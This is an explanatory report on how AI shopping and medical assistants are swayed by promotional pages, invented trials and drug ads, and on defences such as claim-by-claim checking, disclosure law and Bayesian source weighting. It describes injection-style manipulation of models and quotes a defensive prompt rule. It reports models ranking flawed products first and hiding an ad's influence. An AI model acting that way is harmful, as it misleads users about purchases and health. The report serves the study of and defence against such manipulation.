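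Whether the models made a mistake is also debatable. Their instructions were to choose based on "description, price, rating, and review count", and they could not check the trial or decline to choose. If some such claims are true, a claimed trial is a sensible way to decide between two otherwise identical products. A model that gave the claim only slight weight could still pick the product every time, so the 73.3% rate does not measure how sure the models were of the trial.

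Chu and Hou offer a better measure of how much the claim mattered. In a separate test without sales language, they gave the invented brand a real advantage and increased it in steps. The brand won half the comparisons once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. Adding one sentence about an invented trial made the brand win as often as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3% discount would, a modest advantage equal to about $3 off a $20 moisturiser.

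Chu and Hou did not test whether an invented trial could make up for a worse product, but Wen and colleagues tested something similar. Their promoted products nearly always lacked a feature the shopper had asked for. Padding the page with vague benchmarks and expert phrases still raised the rate at which flawed products reached the top three by 41 to 66 percentage points, depending on the model. Language that sounds like evidence can therefore help a worse product, not just decide between equal ones, at least with the models they tested.

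The invented trial influenced the models' choices after retrieval. Chu and Hou built a simple system that retrieved product descriptions by similarity of meaning before a model chose among them. The authority claim hardly changed a description's similarity to the question, but once the system had retrieved all ten descriptions, the models chose the product with the claim 81% of the time. The test was small and used a single retrieval method, and commercial search is more elaborate. The result fits the finding by Chen and Koudas that matching the user's question is what helps a page get cited. This evidence suggests that a seller needs relevant wording to get a page retrieved, and that the overclaim then makes the model more likely to choose the product.

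### Labels and warnings that models did not act on

People can discount a text if they know it is an advertisement. In *Ad-verse Effects* (The Lancet Digital Health, November 2026), researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested whether a label has the same effect on models. Shryock (2026) describes the design in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. The researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case appeared either alone or directly after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The patient's details and the treatment choices stayed the same.

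The study tested placed advertising, not retrieved content. It put one advertisement immediately before the question, where it would be hard to overlook and the model did not have to find it among other pages. Whether consumer assistants work this way depends on the company. According to Chu and Hou, OpenAI says that it generates ChatGPT's answers independently of the ads it shows below them. If so, the study's result does not apply to those ads. A company could also instruct its model to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user removed the effect of such an instruction in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful.

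Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

The effect varied widely between companies. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, it was more than 20 points for each of the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 showed no clear effect. Yet Sonnet 4.6 picked Chu and Hou's invented brand 55% of the time because of a made-up trial. A model that resists a labelled advertisement may therefore still accept an unlabelled claim, although drugs and moisturisers differ in other ways too.

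The advertisements mostly shifted the models' choices among clinically acceptable treatments. They did not clearly increase the choice of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. The shopping results were much more alarming, because promotion regularly put unsuitable products first. One likely reason for the difference is that the models had learned about the drugs in training and could weigh the advertisements against that knowledge. Wen and colleagues invented the product names in the shopping tests, so the models had no such knowledge. A new brand of supplement gummies is probably more like an invented product than a well-studied heart drug, so the medical result offers limited reassurance about supplements sold online.

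The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of the free-text answers that the researchers examined, so patients would rarely have known about its influence or had that reason to check the answer. The rate ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, while other answers repeated 19.4%. Part of that gap is to be expected, because anyone who recommends a drug will tend to give the same reasons as its manufacturer, and some of those reasons are true.

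Recognising a seller did not reliably help in the shopping experiment either. In two of the six failures that Wen and colleagues published in detail, Gemma's answer noted that the rewritten page was "seller-controlled" but still ranked the seller's product first. Recognising the product's flaw was also not enough. After the rewrite, flawed products reached Gemma's top three 58.6% of the time when its answer still mentioned the flaw and 92.8% of the time when it no longer did. DeepSeek often promoted the product even when it cited the document that contradicted the seller.

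General warnings in the prompt had a limited effect too. The standard prompt told every model to ignore instructions inside the documents and not to "infer strong satisfaction from vague marketing language", but the models regularly made that inference anyway. The warning about instructions may have worked better, since instructions alone had the smallest effect of any technique on Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Flawed products promoted this way still reached 83.2% of Devstral's top threes, but Devstral's rate was above 70% for every technique, so it may have responded to promotion of any kind.

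### Checking the evidence before ranking

Wen and colleagues tried five remedies that changed only the model's instructions. In the simplest, a defensive prompt, they told the model to treat the documents as evidence, not to assume an important claim was true unless the sources clearly supported it, and to let any uncertainty affect the ranking. This reduced the rate at which flawed products reached the top three by 15.1 points with Gemma and 11.0 with Qwen, but by only 4.4 with DeepSeek and 2.8 with Devstral.

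The most effective remedy made the model check each product's claims against the evidence before ranking anything. The model had to list the claims that mattered to the shopper, mark each one as supported, contradicted, unverified or in need of checking, and cite the relevant lines. In the CanopyMeet case, it would list SSO on the cheapest plan, note that the sources conflict, and cite the document that contradicts the seller. This reduced the rate by 39.2 points with Qwen, 29.7 with Gemma, 25.8 with DeepSeek and 17.7 with Devstral.

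The order of the steps seems to matter. Another remedy asked for a reason and a citation for each recommendation but no separate check beforehand. It slightly increased the number of flawed products in the top three with Qwen and Devstral, and made no difference with DeepSeek. With Gemma, flawed products fell by 15 points, but the share of top threes that included one of the best products also fell, from 67.9% to 50.0%. A model can easily find a reason and a citation for a product on the seller's own page.

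A prompt that told models to weigh all the sources against each other and not let one promotional document dominate helped less than the claim-by-claim check. It reduced the rate by 11.5 points with Gemma and by less with the other models. A prompt that singled out instructions to AI systems had almost no effect. The standard prompt already covered such instructions, and most of the promotional pages didn't contain any.

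Even with the claim-by-claim check, which was the best remedy, flawed products still reached the top three in 39.1% of Qwen's answers and 73.2% of Devstral's, compared with 8.1% and 12.7% when the seller's page was truthful. The check helped Qwen find good products more often, but the share of top-three lists that included one of the best products fell from 57.7% to 51.4% with DeepSeek and from 47.9% to 43.4% with Devstral.

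Checking worked better against false claims than against omissions. For one realistic page, a checklist that falsely marked a requirement as met, the check cut the rate from 76.1% to 31.1% for Qwen and from 75.4% to 40.2% for Gemma. For another, a comparison that left out the product's limitation, the rate fell only from 82.2% to 49.2% for Qwen and from 84.0% to 63.4% for Gemma. This would be expected if the models mainly checked the statements in front of them. A model can compare a false statement with the other documents, but to notice a missing caveat it has to start from what the shopper needs and look for what the page leaves out.

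### Which cues count as evidence

Attempts to hurry the buyer had almost no effect on Claude and Gemini, and a bare command to rank a product first had relatively little effect on Gemma and Qwen. Neither kind of text answers a shopper's question, whereas a clinical trial, a checklist of requirements or a "quick answer" appears to. The models often accepted such text even when it was invented or vague, or when they had identified it as coming from the seller. Its relevance to the question seems to have affected their responses more than its source or truth did. This would also explain why popularity had such uneven effects, since it is debatable whether other people's satisfaction is relevant to one's own choice.

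A claim like "completely safe" is directly relevant to a question about safety, so checking for relevance doesn't protect against it. Claude's response to the aggressive trial claims is the clearest sign in these experiments that an implausibly strong claim can count against a product. None of the three directly compared an absolute safety claim with a properly qualified one.

A claim also counts for more when competitors don't make it. Chu and Hou had the models choose among ten products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. Without sales language, the models always chose the real brand. When one invented brand claimed a clinical trial, the real brand's share fell to 19.8%. When all nine did, it recovered to 93.8%, presumably because the claim no longer set any of them apart. When only some of the invented brands made the claim, the models never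 chose the others in 1,414 trials. An honest newcomer in this market would therefore have had a strong reason to invent a clinical trial, even though the advantage almost disappeared once every newcomer claimed one. Each brand had only one description, and Wen and colleagues rewrote only one page at a time, so neither experiment shows what happens when several pages repeat the same claim.

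## Judging who is speaking and how much their word is worth

In the shopping experiment, Gemma sometimes identified a page as the seller's own and still ranked the seller's product first. Identifying the seller helps only if it changes how much the assistant trusts the page. An assistant handling a sales claim should therefore first find out who published it and what they gain from it, then decide how much weight to give it. After that, it can check the claim against better evidence and word its answer.

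### Signs that a page has something to sell

A disclosure line is the most direct sign that a publisher was paid, but some publishers may print the same line on every page, including articles with no paid links. Disclosure is also a sign that a publisher follows the rules. An assistant that trusts a page with a disclosure less than a similar page without one rewards publishers for hiding their payments.

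Affiliate links contain a code that identifies the site that sent the buyer, so that the shop can pay that site a commission. Companies also use similar codes to count visitors from a newsletter, without paying a commission, so an assistant can mistake these links for affiliate links. It can also miss affiliate links, because it may receive only the text of a page without the link addresses, and because a shortened link hides the code.

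A publisher that ranks its own product first has an obvious conflict of interest, though the product may be the best. The assistant can notice the conflict only if it knows who owns the site. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) include a harder case, in which a trampoline manufacturer runs a review site that also covers competitors' trampolines and appears to belong to an independent trampoline institute. The site's name would not reveal the owner, just as the title "2026 Buyer Guide" did not reveal the seller in the shopping experiment. A publisher with no product of its own can still sell first place in its ranking to another company.

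Identical wording across sites suggests that the text has a single source, but that source may be legitimate. News agencies supply the same report to many newspapers, and dozens of pages may quote the same regulator's warning. Different wording is weak evidence that sources are independent, since a vendor can have a language model rewrite an article for each site. An unusual statistic or a mistake that appears on several sites is a better sign of a common source, because it is harder to disguise.

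*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that neither an answer's fluency nor how well it fitted the question predicted whether its sources were trustworthy. Five experts reviewed AI answers to questions about Iceland and the European Union. They flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The subject was politics, and commercial pages may differ, but judging sources by how good the answer sounds is probably a mistake there too.

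The conditions of a payment also matter. In another of the FTC's examples, a paper company pays a non-profit association a reasonable fee to evaluate its product and then displays the association's seal. If the association collects the fee whether the product passes or fails, it has much less reason to be generous than an affiliate, who earns nothing unless the reader buys.

### What publishers must disclose

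The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of a general ban on deceptive practices, and the agency can act against people who depart from them. Endorsers must disclose a connection with the seller if it might affect how much weight people give the endorsement and a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. Money, free products, family ties and even the chance of a prize can count. The disclosure need not include every detail, but it must make the nature of the connection clear. Online, it must also be "unavoidable", so a note on an influencer's profile page or behind a link labelled "more" is not enough.

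Two of the FTC's examples closely resemble the pages that assistants retrieve. In one, a blogger reviews coffee makers and earns a commission when readers buy through a link. The blogger must disclose the commission clearly, even though no manufacturer influenced the reviews. In the other, a site ranks wireless headphones and accepts money from manufacturers for higher places. The FTC considers this ranking deceptive even if the site discloses the payments, because they determine the order. An assistant therefore can't conclude from a standard affiliate notice that a ranking is honest.

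The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. These include using editorial content to promote a product without disclosing that the trader paid for it, and posing as a consumer or otherwise giving the impression that a trader has no business purpose. For practices not on the list, failing to identify commercial intent is a misleading omission if the intent is not apparent from the context and the failure is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

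According to EU Monitor, a 2019 amendment added fake consumer reviews and hidden advertising in search results to the list. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the Directive with a regulation. The proposal notes that the Directive already applies to traders outside the EU who target consumers inside it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal keeps the Directive's substance, and that Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

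Despite these rules, a missing disclosure is weak evidence that nobody paid. Sometimes the law doesn't require one. A film star who praises a food's taste in a television commercial need not mention the fee, because viewers expect the star to be paid. In other cases it is unclear who has to comply. Luzak notes in *Influencer marketing as a potentially unfair commercial practice* that the Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive avoids a black-and-white test of whether an influencer counts as a trader. Many people who should disclose don't. Twardowska (2026) describes this problem on social media in *Influencers Mostly Skip Disclosure*, and there is no obvious reason to expect perfect compliance from affiliate sites.

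The assistant may also miss a disclosure that is on the page. Both sets of rules are written for people looking at a screen. The FTC judges a visual disclosure by features such as its size, contrast and location, and the Directive lets publishers make disclosures with images or sounds. A large "Sponsored" badge could satisfy the law and be obvious to human readers, yet be lost when a system extracts only the text.

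### How far a claim should change the odds

Once the assistant has some idea who is making a claim, Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate what the claim is worth. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. If the source is equally likely to make the claim either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds that the claim is true don't change.

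Suppose a safe casino is one that pays out winnings and looks after players' money, and affiliates call 95% of safe casinos and 90% of unsafe ones safe. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. If the odds that a casino is safe were even beforehand, an affiliate calling it safe raises them to 1.06 to 1, which is a 51% chance.

Suppose a regulator's blacklist contains 40% of unsafe casinos and one in every 200 safe casinos, perhaps a well-run foreign company without a local licence. The table compares the two sources, starting from even odds each time.

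| Evidence | How often, if the casino is safe | How often, if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An affiliate calls it safe | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| An affiliate reviews it without calling it safe | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| It is on the blacklist | 0.5% | 40% | 0.0125 | 1% |
| It is not on the blacklist | 99.5% | 60% | 1.66 | 62% |

One blacklist entry would outweigh praise from about 80 affiliates, even if each had judged the casino independently. An affiliate's failure to call the casino safe is also much stronger evidence than the usual praise, because it is rarer than praise and twice as common for unsafe casinos as for safe ones.

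All these percentages are invented. Researchers could estimate real ones by comparing what affiliates wrote about casinos that were later found to cheat players with what they wrote about casinos that weren't. But the conclusion about the blacklist doesn't depend on precise figures. If the regulator wrongly listed one safe casino in 20, a listed casino would still have only an 11% chance of being safe. A more practical danger is that the assistant could confuse casinos with similar names, or rely on a list that is out of date or covers only one country.

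The starting odds that a product is good should also depend on what it is and who sells it. Even odds would be too generous for a casino that advertises its lack of identity checks and too harsh for a kettle from a large retailer. An affiliate's praise would barely change either estimate.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. In the calculation, the affiliate's praise slightly raised the chance that the casino was safe. An assistant that cut the chance from 50% to 20% because of that praise would be assuming that affiliates praise unsafe casinos four times as often as safe ones. Unsafe casinos might pay higher commissions and so attract more praise, but an assistant would need evidence of this before counting praise against a casino. Qiu and Mei (2026) argue in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that not all commercial influence is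 harmful, since people with limited attention may benefit when a system shows them relevant products. They are concerned that users cannot discount influence they don't perceive.

### Copies and independent sources

Ten pages copied from one press release provide no more evidence than one. After the assistant has read the first, the other nine would contain the same words whether the casino was safe or not, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. An assistant that multiplied the odds by 1.06 for every copy would put the chance that the casino is safe at 63% after ten pages and over 99% after a hundred. This could realistically happen, since hundreds of sites carried the press release about the "bestselling" book.

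An independent source does not gain from the claim and did not copy it from someone who does. By this test, the Associated Press's copy of that press release was not independent. For the same reason, a newspaper's reputation for careful reporting is little evidence that a press release it reprinted without checking is accurate.

Whether sources are independent depends on how each publisher reached its conclusions. Two magazines that each bought an air purifier and measured its performance provide two pieces of evidence, even if their results are identical. Ten affiliates who wrote their own articles about a casino may provide much less evidence, because the commission gives them all the same reason to praise it. Research can have this problem too. In one of the FTC's examples, a drug company pays a substantial share of the cost of a study that an outside organisation designs and runs. The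 FTC wants the company's advertisements to disclose the payment, because knowing about it could affect how much weight people give the results.

### When a seller's words and silence are informative

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models how much a listener can learn from a better-informed adviser who wants to influence them and can say anything without penalty. In a version of their standard example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a reviewer wants readers to think it is 10 points better than it is, which readers know. At best, the reviewer can credibly use only two grades, "poor" for products below 30 and "good" for the rest. With finer grades, the reviewer would be tempted to move weak products up a grade, and readers would stop believing the distinctions. If the reviewer wants to add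 25 points or more, readers can learn nothing from the review.

In the extreme case, an affiliate wants a sale whatever the product's quality and never expects to see the reader again. Such an affiliate is just as likely to praise a bad product as a good one, so its praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of quality. A publisher that depends on returning readers is less biased, so its reviews can provide some evidence even if it earns commissions. This is one reason not to treat all affiliate pages alike.

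The result applies to claims that can be made without expense or penalty and that readers can't check, so it doesn't cover many of a seller's statements. The seller sets the price and is usually the best source for it, though delivery charges, the date and the country may change what the buyer pays. Sellers also know their products' dimensions, ingredients and ports, and a buyer can discover a false figure soon after opening the box. An assistant that refused to use these statements would lose some of the most accurate information on the web.

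However, a number alone doesn't make a statement a specification. The invented keyboard's claim to reduce wrist pressure by 62.3% was very precise, but an ordinary buyer could not have tested it. The keyboard's weight, which a buyer could check, would have deserved more trust. Even then, the seller has to be a real business that would suffer from complaints and returns, because a fake shop can use its listed price as bait.

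Admissions against the speaker's own interest deserve the most trust. Suppose a gummies company warns people who take blood-pressure tablets not to use its product. If companies publish this warning 60% of the time when the combination is dangerous and 5% of the time when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 12, and the warning raises a 10% chance of danger to 57%. General advice to consult a doctor has a ratio close to 1 if nearly every supplement company prints it. A reviewer can invent a harmless drawback, such as that the product often sells out, to make the praise seem balanced. Criticism of a competitor serves the speaker's interest, so it doesn't count as an admission. The FTC gives the example of an exterminator who buys fake negative reviews of rival exterminators.

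Silence can be informative when sellers can prove what they say. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a seller who can withhold facts but can't lie about them. If five gummies companies have laboratory purity scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and none publishes its score, shoppers assume the average, 60. The companies with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. Shoppers then expect an average of 40 from the remaining three, so the company with 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the company with 40 publishes. Only the company with 20 stays silent, and shoppers can infer from its silence that its score is the lowest.

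This reasoning works only if shoppers know that the seller has the information, the seller can prove it easily, and shoppers notice when it is missing. A casino's licence meets all three conditions fairly well. The casino knows whether it has one, gains customers by showing the number, and can expect a careful player to look it up in the regulator's register. If the whole site contains no licence number, the assistant should become much more doubtful. But a small company selling a new supplement may never have paid for a clinical trial, so its silence about trials doesn't imply that one went badly.

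An assistant should open the full page before treating anything as missing, because it may have received only an excerpt. It should also compare the page with similar ones, since an omission is weak evidence about one company if all its competitors omit the same information.

### Unknown sellers and famous brands

Discounting unfamiliar sellers could protect companies that are already famous. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested whether AI search already favours such companies. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity 80 Italian questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google. With web search on, the models mentioned and cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

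Web search did not reduce popular brands' advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred when the models relied on memory and 0.89 more when they could search. This part of the audit doesn't prove the models were unfair, because popular brands may have better products or sell them in more places.

In an experiment, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the brand and product names on one page. That page's average rank fell by 0.44 places, from 3.21 with its real names to 3.65 with invented ones. A less popular real brand also ranked 0.19 places better than an invented one, but the difference between more and less popular real brands was too small to be clear. When a model was given the product page, recognising the brand seems to have mattered more than how popular the brand was.

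The loss is modest, and some of it may be reasonable. With an unfamiliar name, a model has no record of satisfied customers, or even evidence that the company exists. The experiment also used Italian questions and developer interfaces, with web search turned off, so a real new company might do better or worse in a consumer app.

Improving the page's writing without changing its facts raised its rank by only 0.02 places, which is the more worrying result for an honest newcomer. In Chu and Hou's experiment, by contrast, an invented clinical trial often led models to choose an unknown brand. The two experiments used different models and products, but they suggest that a newcomer may gain more from a false claim than from a clear description of a good product.

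An assistant should discount overclaims from famous sellers as much as those from unknown ones. The claim "completely safe" is no better supported when a well-known company makes it, and affiliates earn commissions on famous brands too. A well-known company may still deserve more confidence because independent testers have examined its products for years, but that confidence should rest on the tests, not the company's fame. If an assistant finds no independent evidence about a newcomer, it should leave its confidence in the newcomer's claims unchanged rather than lower it.

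The assistant can also give more weight to evidence that a new company can obtain, such as a licence or a laboratory certificate that the issuer will confirm. Details about the user may help too. When Monaco and colleagues added three sentences about a buyer's circumstances and attitude to price, the models favoured popular brands somewhat less, though the change was clear for only two of the three buyers described. Laboratory certificates cost money, so even a fair rule about evidence will favour companies that can afford them.

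## Checking claims that something is fair, safe or legal

After judging who is speaking, an assistant still has to check the claim. Four steps work for most claims that something is fair, safe or legal:

1. Restate the claim so that it could be false.
2. List the conditions it leaves out.
3. Name the record or study that would settle it, then look for it.
4. If there is no such record, work out what may still be asserted.

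Restating the claim shows whether there is anything to check. No evidence could refute "a wonderfully fair casino", so the assistant can drop it as puffery. "Every player gets paid within 24 hours" can be checked, because a single player who waited longer would refute it.

An assistant should use the user's situation to work out which conditions a claim leaves out. Someone who takes blood-pressure tablets, for example, needs to know whether a product interacts with them, even if the seller doesn't mention it. In the shopping experiment, models that checked each claim against the evidence caught false statements more often than omissions.

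Naming the record before searching makes the assistant less likely to accept weaker evidence, such as ten affiliate reviews when only a regulator's register can confirm a casino's licence. It also helps the assistant interpret a failed search. A register should list every licence holder, so a casino's absence from it is strong evidence that the casino has no licence. A web search is much less complete, so finding no reports of harm proves little.

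### Fair: what a "provably fair" game proves

A "fair" casino could be one that doesn't rig its results, one that offers reasonable odds or one that pays its winners. Many online casinos that take cryptocurrency advertise "provably fair" games. The phrase refers to a real cryptographic method, but one that deals only with rigging.

It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and a tiny change in the text produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find another text with the same string. A dice game typically works like this:

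1. The casino picks a long random text, called the server seed, and keeps it secret. It shows the player only the seed's hash.
2. The player chooses a text of their own, called the client seed.
3. For each bet, the casino's software combines the two seeds with the number of the bet, hashes the combination and converts the output into a roll between 0 and 100.
4. When the player has finished with a server seed, the casino reveals it. The player hashes it, compares the result with the hash from the beginning, and recalculates every roll.

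Suppose the output for one bet begins with 7f3a91c2, a base-16 number equal to 2,134,544,834. Eight such characters can take 4,294,967,296 different values. Dividing the first number by the second and multiplying by 100 gives a roll of 49.70. If the player wins on rolls below 49.50, this bet loses. Once the casino has revealed its seed, the player can repeat the calculation and confirm that the roll was 49.70.

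If everything matches, the casino did not change its seed after seeing the player's bets. This is an advantage over an ordinary online slot machine, where players have to trust the operator or a testing laboratory. But the player must choose the client seed after seeing the hash, because a casino that knows the client seed in advance can try server seeds until it finds one that suits the casino. Some sites fill in the client seed automatically, which makes this possible. With a 49.5% chance of winning each bet, about one server seed in 930 would make the player lose the first ten bets. A computer could find one almost instantly, and every later check would still succeed.

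The player also has to run the check, preferably with software that doesn't come from the casino. The check covers only games that use the method, so a casino may advertise a provably fair dice game while earning most of its money from slots that players can't check this way.

The method also leaves the odds open. In the dice game above, a $1 bet wins 49.5% of the time and returns $2, including the stake. The average return is 0.495 × $2 = $0.99, so the player loses 1% of the money staked on average. This percentage is the house edge:

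house edge = 1 − (chance of winning × amount returned per $1 staked)

If the same game paid out only on rolls below 45, the house edge would be 10% and every hash would still match. A 1% edge is low for a casino. A bet on red in European roulette wins 18 times in 37, an edge of 2.7%. An assistant can therefore calculate from a game's published rules how its odds compare with those of other games. However, no game with a house edge is fair in the sense of giving both sides an equal chance.

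The house edge applies to money bet, not money deposited, and players usually bet the same money many times. Someone who deposits $200 and makes 1,000 bets of $1 loses $10 on average, or 5% of the deposit. A player with enough money to keep going has about a 36% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets, 16% after 10,000 and less than 0.1% after 100,000.

A valid hash also doesn't show that the casino will pay. A casino could calculate every roll honestly and then refuse a withdrawal because of a rule in its bonus terms. The best evidence on payment comes from decisions by regulators, courts and independent dispute services. Complaints on review sites are weaker evidence, since people who lost money have a reason to complain and competitors can post fake reviews, though many detailed complaints about the same refusal would be worth mentioning. Nor does a valid hash show that the casino has a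 licence, because anyone can run the software without one.

If the assistant finds only the casino's own description of the game, it can still work out the house edge and explain what the method lets a player check. It can't say that the casino pays its winners, or that the results are honest unless somebody has tested them, so it has no basis for calling the casino "fair" without qualification.

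### Safe: what is in the gummies, and who took them

Germain quotes the gummies company whose claim reached users through AI Overviews as saying that its product "is free from side effects and therefore safe in every respect". A testable version of this claim is that nobody who takes the gummies has an unwanted effect from them. The "therefore" is also mistaken, because even an ingredient with no side effects could come in a contaminated product or interfere with a medicine.

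The claim leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know, including what the gummies contain. Cannabis products may contain CBD, THC (the compound that makes people high) or both. The dose also matters, as do the buyer's age, other medicines, any pregnancy and plans to drive. THC in food can take an hour or two to have its full effect, so people sometimes take a second gummy because the first seems weak.

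There is good evidence about the safety of CBD because it is also a medicine. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Epidiolex, a CBD drug for severe forms of epilepsy. Its label lists sleepiness, diarrhoea and reduced appetite among its common side effects, and carries a warning about liver injury. In a randomised trial that Florian and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, 201 healthy adults took CBD or a placebo for 28 days. Liver enzymes rose to more than three times the normal limit in 5.6% of the people who took CBD and in nobody who took the placebo. Such a rise is a warning sign of liver damage but is not itself an illness.

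This refutes the claim that CBD has no side effects, but it doesn't show that one gummy a day is dangerous. Participants in the trial took 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day. Someone who weighs 70 kg would need 14 gummies of 25 mg a day to match that dose. An assistant that cited the trial as proof that the gummies damage the liver would be overstating the evidence of harm.

Side effects in healthy adults are only part of the answer for a user who takes blood-pressure tablets, because CBD can slow down liver enzymes that break down many medicines, which can leave more of the medicine in the blood. "Blood-pressure tablets" covers several types of drug, and CBD does not affect them all in the same way, so the assistant needs an interaction reference for the particular drug. If the user hasn't named it, the assistant can't settle the question from any source.

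The packet may not contain what the label states, either. Bonn-Miller and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2017 that only 31% of 84 CBD products they bought online had accurate labels, and that 21% contained THC. Those products were oils, tinctures and vaping liquids, and the market may have changed since. Still, with labels this unreliable, a general fact about CBD can't establish what a particular gummy will do. A laboratory analysis of the same batch would help if the laboratory itself confirms it.

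#### What "nobody has had a problem" is worth

A seller might reply that 300 customers have tried the gummies and none had a problem. If the gummies harmed 1% of users, the chance that all 300 customers would avoid harm would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make a perfect record even less likely. The customers' experience therefore rules out rates much above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not rates slightly below 1%.

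Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. If none of *n* people suffered a certain harm, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate *p*. When *p* is small, it is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 2.996/*n*.

| People observed, none harmed | Highest rate still compatible with this |
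|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 injuries among a million buyers, so the experience of 300 customers is very weak support for a seller's claim that a product is "completely safe".

The rule also assumes that somebody checked every user for harm, but sellers usually hear only from customers who choose to write. If one harmed customer in ten complains, no complaints from 300 customers would be compatible with a harm rate of about 10%. The people observed must also resemble the person asking. If none of the 300 took blood-pressure tablets, their experience provides no direct evidence about the interaction. A month without problems also can't rule out harm that takes a year to develop.

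For common complaints such as headaches, a study needs a comparison group, because some people will have headaches anyway. A seller could report that a trial found "no significant difference" in headaches between the gummies and a placebo, but a small trial may simply have had too few people to detect a difference.

#### "Clinically proven" and "FDA registered"

"Clinically proven" should mean that a trial in people showed a particular result. The assistant needs to find out what the trial measured, whether it used the same product at the same dose, and whether it had a control group. A trial of the ingredient at ten times the dose would not prove anything about the gummies, and a trial that measured only whether people slept better would not prove that the gummies are safe. If the invented skincare trial that influenced the models in the earlier experiment had been real, and none of its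 120 participants had been harmed, the rule of three would still allow a rate of harm of up to 2.5%. If half the participants had used a placebo, the limit would be about 5%.

"FDA registered" establishes much less. US law requires companies that make food, including supplements, for the American market to register their factories with the FDA. Registration gives the agency a factory's location but doesn't involve testing the product, and the FDA does not approve supplements before companies sell them. Under an FDA rule for medical devices, it is misleading to suggest that registration amounts to official approval. For a drug, "FDA approved" is a much stronger claim because it means the agency reviewed the evidence for a specific use. Anyone can look the drug up in the FDA's database.

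Supplement labels often say that the FDA has not evaluated the seller's statements, because the law requires this disclaimer when a seller claims that a supplement supports some function of the body. A web page may carry both the disclaimer and the phrase "made in an FDA-registered facility", and an assistant that receives only an excerpt may see the phrase without the disclaimer.

The FTC's 2022 guidance on health products calls for "competent and reliable scientific evidence" behind claims about both benefits and safety. For health benefits, the agency generally expects randomised, controlled trials in humans. Customer testimonials don't meet the standard, however many there are. The seller must have the evidence before making the claim, and a seller who advertises a particular level of proof must have at least that much.

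An assistant can't infer that a claim is true just because the FTC would object to a false one. The agency doesn't approve advertisements in advance and can pursue only some of the companies that break its rules. A claim without proper evidence may still be true. An assistant can use the FTC's standard to decide what evidence to look for, and can call the claim unsubstantiated if it doesn't find that evidence.

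If no trial of the gummies exists, the assistant can say that it found none. It can still describe CBD's known side effects, the doses at which researchers observed them, and its possible interactions with some medicines. It can't say how often one gummy a day causes harm, and the lack of evidence doesn't justify calling the product either safe or dangerous.

### Legal: where, for whom, for which act and when

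"These gummies are legal" can't be checked until it specifies a place, a person, an act and a date, as in "An adult in Ohio may buy these gummies online in December 2026". The answer may differ for selling the gummies, posting them to another state or taking them on an international flight. It may also change quickly. In November 2025, Congress passed a law narrowing the federal definition of hemp from November 2026, so an assistant can no longer safely base an answer about hemp gummies on a guide from 2024.

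Online casinos that advertise a licence often hold it somewhere other than the reader's country. Many are licensed in Curaçao, a Caribbean island. That licence lets a company operate under Curaçao's law, but to serve customers in Great Britain the company needs a licence from the Gambling Commission. Even inside the European Union, countries don't have to recognise each other's gambling licences, so a Maltese licence isn't enough to serve players everywhere in the EU. "Fully licensed and regulated" can therefore be true and still mislead most of the people who read it. The casinos in the Investigate Europe audit lacked the local licences they needed, whatever licences they held elsewhere.

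To confirm that a casino is licensed, an assistant should check the register of the regulator in the user's own country. It should match the company and the web address as well as the brand, because a fake site can copy a real licence number. Many registers have to be searched through a form, which an assistant may not be able to use. In that case, it can say only that the casino claims to have a licence.

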